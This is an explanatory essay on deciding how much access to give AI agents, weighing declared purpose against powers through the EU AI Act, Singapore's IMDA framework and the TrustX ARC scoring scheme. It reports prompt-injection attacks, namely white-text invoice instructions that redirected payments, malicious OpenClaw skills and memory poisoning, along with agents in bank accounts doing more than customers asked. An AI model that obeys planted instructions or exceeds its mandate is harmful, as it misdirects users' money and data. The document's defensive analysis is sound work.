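# Criteria for deciding how to treat AI agents based on their purpose and foreseeable effects

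## What is being decided, by whom, and on what grounds

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take a series of actions towards a goal a person has set, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. Google's Gemini can do either, and according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, users switch from Chat to Task on the home screen. The tester for TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* tried Task mode on a sweater return. Ordinary Gemini could have found the order in the tester's email and explained the return policy. In Task mode, it also opened the retailer's website, found the order there, worked through the return procedure and filled in the form, then asked whether to submit it.

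Agents like this reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched one called Muse in September, and by the company's own count more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up within a month and a half, as NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports. OpenAI followed later that month with "dots", which run in the background on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). These products are of little use without access to somebody's inbox, accounts or passwords, so somebody has to decide whether to grant that access, how much of it, and on what grounds. The grounds are the hardest to settle, because an agent's purpose and its likely effects don't always support the same decision.

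### An agent for the household bills

For example, a user might tell her personal agent to pay the household bills and find a better savings rate. The agent has her bank login and access to the open web and to her email, where the bills arrive.

The case is invented, but its parts are already on the market. The Blaze reports that Gemini Tasks can pay bills, logging in with passwords the user has saved with Google. Google's announcement describes how Gemini, given access to a utility's website and past statements, traced most of the excess in a surprise $389 electricity bill to a heat pump that switched on around 4 p.m., in the middle of peak pricing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* cites a note by Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, that compares the 0.1% interest an average American checking account pays with the 3.3% to 5% available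 elsewhere. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $330 to $500.

The household agent's bank login deserves particular attention because it gives access to much more than a list of balances. Muse connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a financial data network, which lets users share balances and transactions with Muse. Plaid's announcement does not describe Muse moving money.

### What an agent can do, and how much it decides

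The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that people often confuse. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, including transactions, and depends on the agent's tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and depends on the agent's instructions and how much humans are involved in the work.

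Within action-space, IMDA distinguishes between agents that can only read information in a system and agents that can also write to it, changing what is there. IMDA singles out agents whose main tool is a computer and a browser, because they can take any action a person could take with the same equipment. The household agent is one of these, so it can at least attempt anything its user could do on the bank's website, including paying a stranger.

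An agent that compares savings rates all night unsupervised, but cannot move money, has high autonomy and a small action-space. One that can do anything on the bank's website, but must ask before every step, has low autonomy and a large action-space. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction, though it calls action-space "agency". It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and divides it into five levels named after the user's remaining role. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the household agent.

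| Level | The user's role | How the work divides | The household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user pays the bills; the agent finds the amount due when she asks |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any time | The agent fills in payment forms while the user compares savings accounts |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and feedback | The agent draws up a payment plan and asks how quickly she may need her savings |
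| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature | The agent pays the bills and stops before it opens a new account |
| L5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has a log and an off-switch | The agent pays, switches banks and moves the savings; she can read about it |

Scales like this have a long history, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues add the claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. To illustrate it, they keep the model, tools, computer and user's request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) the same and change only the user's role. At L2 the user edits the agent's plan directly, at L3 she has to ask for changes, and at L4 she can only see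 it. These are sketches, not experiments, but they show how a very capable agent can still be given little autonomy.

A real product may not fit a single level. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a catalogue entry on an earlier OpenAI product, gives a range of L2 to L4 because the user can take over, the agent can ask for feedback, and in some cases the agent proceeds if it gets none. The level names can also be confusing because another scale uses them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI rather than the user, and the consultant ranks below the collaborator.

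### Who decides, and what they can choose

The household agent needs approval from more than one party. Its user is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. She knows what she asked for and why, but to predict how the software will behave, she has little beyond what the provider says and her own experience.

The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, is better placed because it can choose the agent's tools and permissions and test it before it goes live. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, set limits on an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles password resets on its own, needs an engineer's sign-off to correct a faulty connection between systems, and does not handle security changes.

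The service an agent uses, such as a bank, also has to decide how to treat it. The bank neither built nor deployed the agent, and it may see little more than a correct password and a series of clicks, with no view of the instruction behind them. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* names Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that already bar agents from transacting for customers. Banks have some grounds for a ban. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* relays an Axios report that banks have found agents in customer accounts that seemed to be doing more than the customers had asked, although the reports establish no financial losses. But a ban is weak evidence of danger, because companies can also have commercial reasons for it. The Stanford economist Neale Mahoney told CBS News that firms block agents because agents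 make it harder for them to increase revenue, and a bank that pays 0.1% on deposits has an obvious reason to dislike software that looks for accounts paying 4%.

Each of these deciders has roughly the same choices, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Refuse the agent.
2. Give it read-only access, so that it can see information but cannot change anything or move money.
3. Let it act with approval, one consequential step at a time.
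4. Let it act within limits, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted payees.
5. Let it act freely.

Read-only access shrinks an agent's action-space. Requiring approval leaves the action-space unchanged but reduces the agent's autonomy. Limits let the agent decide for itself within set bounds.

OpenAI's Dots have a read-only mode for when nobody has given them work. According to the OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the research tools can read permitted sources and save private notes, but cannot message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users cannot loosen these limits in their settings. ChatGPT Wallet acts with approval, and the user confirms each purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Google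 offers a hard spending cap and an "Always allow" setting for routine steps, which loosens the approval requirement for those steps.

The boundaries between these treatments are less clear in practice. A cap can mean "spend up to this much" or "never propose more than this", and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises users to specify that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. The scope of an approval can also be unclear. Once a user approves a dot's request to sign in to a website, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Approving the sign-in does not mean approving every action that follows, and other checks may still stop a particular action.

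The same agent can also get different treatment for different actions. OpenAI's Custom Rules let the user sort a dot's actions into those it may take alone, those that need the user's approval, and those it may never take. The user of the household agent could let it read every bill and pay the electricity company up to $200 a month, require it to ask before opening an account, and forbid it to do anything with the mortgage.

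### Four meanings of "purpose"

An agent's "purpose" can mean four different things. Choosing among these treatments based on purpose seems natural, but an argument that switches between meanings will go wrong.

In the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. For the household agent, this might be "a personal assistant for everyday tasks", which rules out very little. The assigned task is what the principal has told the agent to do on a given occasion, such as paying the bills or finding a better savings rate. The principal also has a motive for assigning the task, which the agent and the bank may never learn. A son who has his mother's bank login could give the same instruction she would, word for word, but intend the better savings account to be in his own name.

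The remaining sense is the goal the agent actually pursues, meaning the result its steps tend towards, whatever anyone asked for. Software needn't have wishes to have a goal in this sense. The goal can drift from the assigned task in several ways. Sometimes the drift is welcome. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, told Muse to clear out his old emails, and it also let him know that two shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale for less. He hadn't asked it to look for this, but he got $54.11 back, NEPM reports. Sometimes the agent misreads its instructions, a fault that IMDA calls semantic misalignment. For example, the household agent, told to find the best rate, might choose an account that locks the money away for five years.

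Sometimes a third party supplies the goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. In the broadcaster CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security firm Cloudsine, said his team had tried this in a simulated bank by hiding instructions in an invoice in white text. The agent followed them and redirected the money, although the system was not considered especially vulnerable. One demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen in a real household, but it does show that a payment can go to a thief even when the intended purpose, the assigned task and the motive are all innocent.

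### Effects nobody asked for

Effects, too, can be intended or foreseen but unwanted. The user of the household agent intends for her bills to be paid on time and her savings to earn more. But she can foresee that an agent that moves spare cash into savings may leave the checking account short when the mortgage payment is due. An agent that searches her inbox for bills will also come across letters from her doctor, and Search Engine Journal notes that disconnecting an app from a dot stops new access but does not erase what the dot has already saved. As a ground for deciding how to treat an agent, foreseeable effects include all the results, wanted or not, that a reasonable assessor could expect from its task, powers and setting.

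Whether an effect is unwanted also depends on who is asked. Sløk's note describes what could follow if every household used agents to get the best return on its cash: banks could lose a large share of the cheap deposits they lend from. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo alone keep about $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, PYMNTS reports. Hardly any customer who switches accounts intends to weaken a bank's funding, but the bank can foresee that effect and will count it as a cost of letting the agent in, which the customer probably won't.

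### Five views and three questions

People who have thought about the decision disagree on what should settle it. Their positions fall into five broad views:

- Declared purpose: what the provider and the principal say the agent is for should determine how others treat it.
- The agent's powers: what the agent is able to do, and the harm that could follow, should determine its treatment, whatever anyone says it is for.
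- A verified mandate: a service should admit an agent once it can check whom the agent acts for and the limits of what that principal has authorised.
- Restriction by default: an agent should start with little or no access, and whoever wants more for it should have to make the case.
- The customer's choice: the person whose money and data are at stake should decide, and should bear the loss if the decision turns out badly.

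Some of this disagreement is about values, such as who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and evidence won't resolve that part. But much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions.

If an agent's purpose predicts what it will do, a declaration of purpose is useful and easy to obtain. The declaration is much less useful if an invoice can redirect the household agent. A verified mandate has some of the same weakness, since a bank could confirm that the customer authorised the agent to pay bills and still process a payment she never wanted.

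Judging AI agents by their capabilities works only if someone can foresee their effects well enough to grade them, at least roughly. The harder those effects are to foresee, the stronger the case for restricting agents at first and loosening the restrictions later.

The customer's-choice view relies heavily on human approval to reduce the risk, as does anyone who picks "act with approval" as the sensible middle of the scale. Approval is a real safeguard only if people read what they approve. If they tap yes out of habit, the household agent is making payments more or less freely, even though someone approves each one.

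## The case for judging an agent by its declared purpose

The best reason for judging an AI system by its declared purpose is that how much harm it can do depends heavily on what people use it for. Software that compares CVs with job descriptions is a convenience for a job-seeker looking for suitable vacancies. An employer can use the same software to decide whom to interview, and then people can miss out on jobs because of a flaw in it and never learn why. Someone who inspected only the code would have no reason to treat the two uses differently.

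The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts this idea into law. It sorts AI systems largely by intended purpose, and it reserves a "high-risk" category for uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to assess and reduce the risks and make sure the systems work as intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the category to a long list of examples, including these:

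| What the software does | A use that is not high-risk | A high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people with jobs | Ranks vacancies for a job-seeker | Ranks applicants for an employer |
| Handles a loan application | Helps the applicant fill in the form | Scores the applicant's creditworthiness |
| Judges whether to lend to someone | Credit for trading in securities | A mortgage |
| Judges whether a borrower can repay | The borrower is a company | The borrower is a private person |

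A rule based on what the software can do would have trouble separating the last two columns. A rule based on purpose separates them easily, because purpose indicates who will be affected and how badly. Someone refused a mortgage usually loses more than someone refused credit to trade shares. Purpose stands in for expected harm here, and it works only as well as the judgement behind the list of uses.

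A declared purpose also gives an assessor something to check before anyone is hurt. The provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, and by then it should have written the instructions, the technical documents and the sales material. An authority can compare these with each other and with the product, without waiting for a complaint. If the provider later sells the system for something else, the authority can hold the provider to its declaration.

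### From a stated purpose to legal duties

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, the provider's own statements determine a system's intended purpose, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Those statements include advertisements as well as technical documentation.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse generally matters only after classification, because the intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk. If it is, Article 9 requires the provider to identify and address the risks of both the intended use and the foreseeable misuse.

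Article 6 sets out two ways for an AI system to be classified as high-risk. The first concerns products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk on this basis if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

The second route is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk by this route only if its intended purpose includes a specific use that Annex III lists for that area. No other uses count unless the Commission formally amends the list.

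A provider can still exempt an Annex III system if it fits one of four descriptions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
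- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It can't use any of these exemptions if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work.

Without Article 25, a company could easily evade these rules by buying a harmless system and putting it to a serious use. Under that article, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, including a deployer, takes on the legal duties of a provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

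None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says one reason was that technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates, which don't depend on the remaining standards, so companies shouldn't plan on a further extension. Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

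The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. An agent therefore counts as high-risk under the same criteria as any other AI system. The Act gives capability more weight when classifying the general-purpose models that agents run on, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can help place it under stricter rules.

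### What the draft guidelines do with vague purposes

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk category by saying as little as possible about what its product is for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools like Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since people can use them for almost any purpose. The Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, counts vagueness about a product's purpose against the provider.

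If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

A disclaimer doesn't help if the marketing contradicts it. A provider can't exclude recruitment in its terms of service and then advertise the tool for hiring. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of its materials. A provider that does this can keep a general tool out of the high-risk category, so for DLA Piper's clients, the classification seems to depend on what the seller tells people.

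The draft also covers cases where developers divide a high-risk job among several components that are each harmless on their own. If linked components together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would assess them as one system, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate their actions. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer alone, because under the draft human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

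These positions could still change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft on 12 November. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

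### A summariser that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for summarising reports and correspondence. Its instructions, website and technical documents all describe that use and rule out recruitment. Annex III doesn't list summarising documents, so the agent isn't high-risk.

An employer then connects it to a folder of job applications. At first the agent only extracts each applicant's qualifications and files them in a database that recruiters can search. This is recruitment work, but the draft exempts an almost identical example on the grounds that the function is clearly defined and has no material effect on who gets the job.

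Next, the employer asks the agent to rank the applicants. Evaluating candidates is a listed use under Annex III, and the European Commission interprets "evaluate" to include any scoring or ranking of a person's suitability, merit or potential. This applies even if people make the final choice, as long as the agent's ranking appreciably influences them. The exemptions don't apply, because a ranking is a value judgement that goes well beyond a procedural or preparatory task. It would probably also count as profiling, because the agent is using personal data to assess how well someone would do a job.

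The employer has therefore moved the same software into a different legal category with a single new instruction. Applicants have good reason to want that result. The draft justifies strict treatment on the grounds that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that employers hold far more power and information than applicants do. Neither reason applies to summarising a sales report.

The boundary isn't always clear. Under the draft, labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" is more than a narrow procedural task, and a summary can have a similar effect without any labels. An agent that summarises a ten-page application in five lines has to decide what to leave out, and a recruiter who sees only those five lines may never learn about the applicant's most relevant job. The summary could affect the shortlist before anyone asks for a ranking.

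Under Article 25, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes how repurposing a system for a high-risk area can bring new obligations. It is less clear how much an employer has to do to change a system's purpose. Connecting the agent to hiring records and setting it up to rank every applicant looks like a change of purpose, but one manager typing one question is a harder case. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

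If the seller had promoted the agent for shortlisting, its disclaimer would have failed, and the seller would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning. The purpose-based approach is attractive partly because it assigns responsibility to whoever promoted or introduced the serious use.

But the example also shows a weakness in the claim that purpose can be checked in advance. An authority that read all of the seller's documents would find nothing wrong, because the change happened later, inside the employer's systems. The authority might hear about it only when a rejected applicant complained. An advance check covers only declared uses, and someone who changes the use has little incentive to report it.

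### Agents without a fixed purpose

The summariser at least started with a definite job. Federico Faroldi, who directs a research centre on AI and reasoning at the University of Pavia, argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) that a sufficiently general agent has no such job to assess, because its value lies in doing whatever its user needs. Its provider could declare that it is for "helping users", but that purpose is too broad to identify any particular risks, and one narrow enough to identify them would misdescribe the product.

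Faroldi also argues that an assessor can't list the ways people might misuse a general agent. People can misuse a coffee machine in a limited number of ways, but an agent can combine ordinary actions into sequences its developer never considered. He adds that an agent can change the risks while it works, for example by sending an email or starting a transaction. He regards these as problems with the concepts themselves, so he doesn't expect better data or more careful testing to solve them.

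In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati, policy researchers at The Future Society, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that its requirements often fit them badly. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that somebody can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation. They also note that the Act doesn't include prompt injection among the attacks it tells system providers to guard against.

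Gardhouse and Oueslati want, in large part, better technical standards and guidance, which would leave classification by purpose in place. Faroldi's objection is more fundamental, because if he is right, there is nothing stable to classify.

The best reply to Faroldi is that people rarely put an agent to work on everything at once. A general agent may have no purpose useful to an assessor when it leaves the provider, but it gets one when a deployer sets it up for a particular job or a principal assigns it a task. The assessor can then consider the agent in that job. Faroldi himself accepts that risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. He suggests, as one measure, adding up the specified rules that the agent might break, with each breach weighted by its likelihood.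 For the household agent, an assessor might list the permitted payees and count how often the agent tries to pay someone else.

The Commission's draft adds a second reply. A provider that won't narrow its agent's declared purpose has to accept the strict treatment, so it can't benefit from being vague. That gives providers a reason to describe their agents honestly and to exclude uses they haven't prepared for.

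I find neither reply complete, and the reason is the same in both cases: a description doesn't restrain an agent.

The household agent can be assessed because its list of payees limits its powers. Without that limit, Faroldi's objection stands, because an agent with a browser and a bank login could do many things that nobody mentioned when describing its job. The draft's rule has a similar gap. It can place a vaguely described agent in the high-risk category, but the provider must then identify the risks of a purpose that rules out almost nothing. If most general assistants end up in that category, it will no longer help anyone tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

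EU lawmakers have gone beyond purpose where they considered the harm grave enough. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, explains that a provider breaks the rule by offering a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a system with an innocent purpose if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The capability to produce the material is not enough on its own for a breach.

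That combination suggests that declared purpose is useful for identifying uses that need extra care, such as hiring and lending, and for making someone responsible for them. It is a much weaker reason for taking less care, because an agent with a harmless purpose may still have the means to do serious damage. Deciding whether purpose predicts an agent's behaviour well enough to justify less care requires evidence from tests and incidents.

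### The household agent, judged by its purpose

On this view, the household agent should be allowed to operate. Annex III doesn't list paying bills or comparing savings rates. The nearest listed use is assessing a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential services to which such an assessment can control access. But the household agent assesses banks on a customer's behalf, so it resembles the job-seeker's tool more than the employer's.

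The user has no duties as a deployer under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Her provider has to be more careful, because "a personal assistant for everyday tasks" is a broad description and a landlord could use the same agent to score the finances of prospective tenants. Unless the provider consistently excludes uses like that, its agent could count as high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if this user only needs help with her bills.

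The Act doesn't tell a bank whether to admit an outside agent. A bank that judged this agent by its declared purpose would admit it and limit it to the assigned task. That task clearly includes paying the electricity company and reading her balance to work out how much a better rate would earn. "Find a better savings rate" covers searching and recommending, but it doesn't clearly cover opening an account and moving her savings there, so the agent should get a new instruction from her before doing either.

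The agent would be able to act on the bills within limits and would have read-only access to the savings. The bank could refuse a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange because the transfer has nothing to do with either task. It would find it much harder to refuse a payment to a thief who had doctored the electricity bill on that ground, since the payment would still look like paying a bill.

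## The case for grading an agent by what it can do

A bank could restrict a household agent to four payees. If a thief then doctored an electricity bill to direct the payment to the thief's own account, the bank could refuse to pay it without considering what the agent is for, because that account isn't one of the four.

People who would grade agents by their powers prefer to rely on permissions, such as whether an agent can pay strangers, rather than on its stated purpose. A purpose is a claim about how someone will use the agent, and that person may be mistaken, lying or about to change their mind. Anyone with access to the computer system can look up a permission and test it. The limit also applies whatever is driving the agent, so an agent that can't pay strangers won't pay them even if it misreads an instruction or follows a planted one.

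Testing matters because a permission can look right on a settings page and still fail. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to using an open-source agent called OpenClaw, warns that underlying system settings can stop a restriction such as network isolation from taking effect. It recommends attempting forbidden actions before relying on the controls. The household agent's user could do a small version of this by asking it to send one dollar to a friend who isn't on the list, but nobody can run a comparable test on the phrase "a personal assistant for everyday tasks".

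### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's framework for AI agents sets out which facts an organisation should consider before deploying one. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the launch in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA has since revised the framework using comments from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May, with an update on 5 June.

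IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the result would be if something went wrong) and likelihood. It lists factors that raise either one, and the right-hand column below applies them to the household agent.

| Factor | What it affects | What raises the risk | The household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Little tolerance for error | Payments have to be exact |
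| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | Reads her inbox and bank records |
| Access to external systems | Both | Data can leak out and planted instructions can get in | Uses the open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Changing data as well as reading it; many tools | Can try anything she could do in a browser |
| Reversibility | Impact | Actions that are hard to undo | May not recover a payment to a thief |
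| Autonomy | Likelihood | Choosing its own steps | Chooses most of them |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Many steps, or difficult judgement | Bills are simple; choosing an account is harder |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Little visibility or control | She can't inspect the provider's software |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents, or feedback loops | One agent, as far as she knows |

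Most of these rows from Singapore's framework describe the agent's powers or the conditions in which it uses them. The first row also takes purpose into account, because how much error people can tolerate depends on what the agent is for. That tolerance differs, for example, between an agent that pays invoices and one that summarises meetings.

IMDA supplies no scores, weights or cut-off, so two assessors could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to let the agent run. The table is more useful as a guide to what to change, since an organisation can alter most of the factors in it before deploying the agent.

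### Limits set before the agent starts

Once an organisation has chosen a suitable use, IMDA advises it to limit the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. The agent should get only the tools and data its task requires. For routine work, the organisation should make the agent follow a set procedure. For risky work, such as running code, the organisation can confine the agent to an isolated environment and keep a way to take the agent offline.

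IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the AI model following instructions. A company could write "do not use the payment tool" in the agent's instructions, but the model might misinterpret that line or follow a contrary one in an email. If the company's access controls block the payment tool, the agent can't call it, whatever instructions it receives. Permissions should also expire, stay with the agent that received them, and never exceed those of the person who granted them.

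Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this approach to a payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, so even a confused agent couldn't transfer more than the director had allowed for that month. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank account numbers, so an attacker who took control of it wouldn't find either in its memory. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and IMDA gives no figures on how the agent has performed.

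### Singapore's advice on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is more like the household agent than a payroll system is. It is a personal assistant that takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can use its user's files, email and applications. It began as a hobby project and became very popular after its release in November 2025.

By default, an OpenClaw agent has all the privileges of the user account that installed it. It can open any file its user can open, including files that hold its own login credentials. Once someone connects it to a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from anyone there. IMDA also cites a database that listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April 2026, with over 100 rated high and more than 10 critical. The developers have since fixed many of the vulnerabilities.

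Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", files of instructions that other people have written. Koi Security, a security firm, found 341 malicious skills on the public marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. An attacker can also plant several notes in the agent's long-term memory at different times, each harmless by itself, that later combine into an instruction to send data out. None of these problems depends on what the owner uses the agent for, so someone who wants help with a holiday itinerary has the same files exposed as someone who wants help with their accounts.

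Most of IMDA's recommendations take powers away:

- Companies should keep the open-source version out of critical systems, and individuals should avoid using it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data.
- Users should set up several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for the calendar and one for coding, instead of a single agent with access to everything.
- They should run it on a separate device or cloud computer, under an account with as few rights as possible.
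- The agent should never hold real passwords. It can send a placeholder to an intermediary program, which fetches the credential from a secure store and inserts it into the request.
- The off-switch, the activity log and the rules on outgoing traffic should sit in a separate system that the agent can't change.
- The software should enforce human approval for payments, deletions and other serious steps, because an agent can "forget" an instruction to ask.

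IMDA drew this advice from its own framework and from the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab and Microsoft. IMDA explains why each measure should help but doesn't measure how much harm any of them prevented. It also acknowledges that the measures make a personal assistant less useful, because the assistant needs broad access. It asks people to accept broad powers deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

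A large organisation can accept much tighter limits. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses agents to draft memos on where its private-banking customers' wealth came from. The agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents, but each has a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. They run only when a predefined workflow calls them, and staff validate the memo and make every decision about the customer. Under IMDA's framework, OCBC then has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

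### Twelve scores and one rule

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which three researchers at the Responsible AI Institute released in July 2026, replaces part of that judgement with scores. An assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The right-hand column below shows ARC's published scores for a typical "transaction agent", one that carries out financial or commercial actions.

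| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One domain or function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or changes content | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
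| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 1 |
| Blast radius (how far harm spreads) | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
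| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or exceptionally valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths (ways data can leave) | Constrained | Several, all controlled | Several tools or external routes | 1 |

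ARC adds up the scores, averages them and records the highest. It then assigns a risk tier:

- Tier 1 (low): every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high): any dimension scores 3, or the agent works at L5, the level of autonomy at which its user only observes.

Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as an off-switch and closer monitoring, and Tier 3 can require outside validation, reports to regulators and approval by the company's board.

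ARC includes the average to help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but the average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is exactly 1 and the agent is in Tier 1. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score has already moved the agent out of Tier 1. The rule therefore reduces to the maximum:

Tier = the highest of the twelve scores, or 3 if autonomy is L5.

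ARC also says that L3 or L4 autonomy moves a borderline case from Tier 1 to Tier 2. It doesn't define "borderline", and a case can't be borderline because of its average score, since the test is whether any score is a 2.

The totals can be misleading for the same reason. An agent that scores 2 on everything has 24 points and belongs in Tier 2, while an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s has only 14 points but belongs in Tier 3. ARC assigns tiers this way so that eleven reassuring answers can't cancel out one alarming answer. This is sensible for a safety check, because an agent that can empty bank accounts is still dangerous if it has no long-term memory.

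### A payment agent scored as read-only

ARC gives its example transaction agent 15 points, an average of 1.25, which places it in Tier 2. ARC scores the agent 1 for action authority, the score for agents that can only read or advise, even though it describes transaction agents as executing purchases, payments and claims. In the table, an agent with authority to execute transactions scores 3. Correcting this raises the total to 17 and the average to 1.42, which moves the agent into Tier 3.

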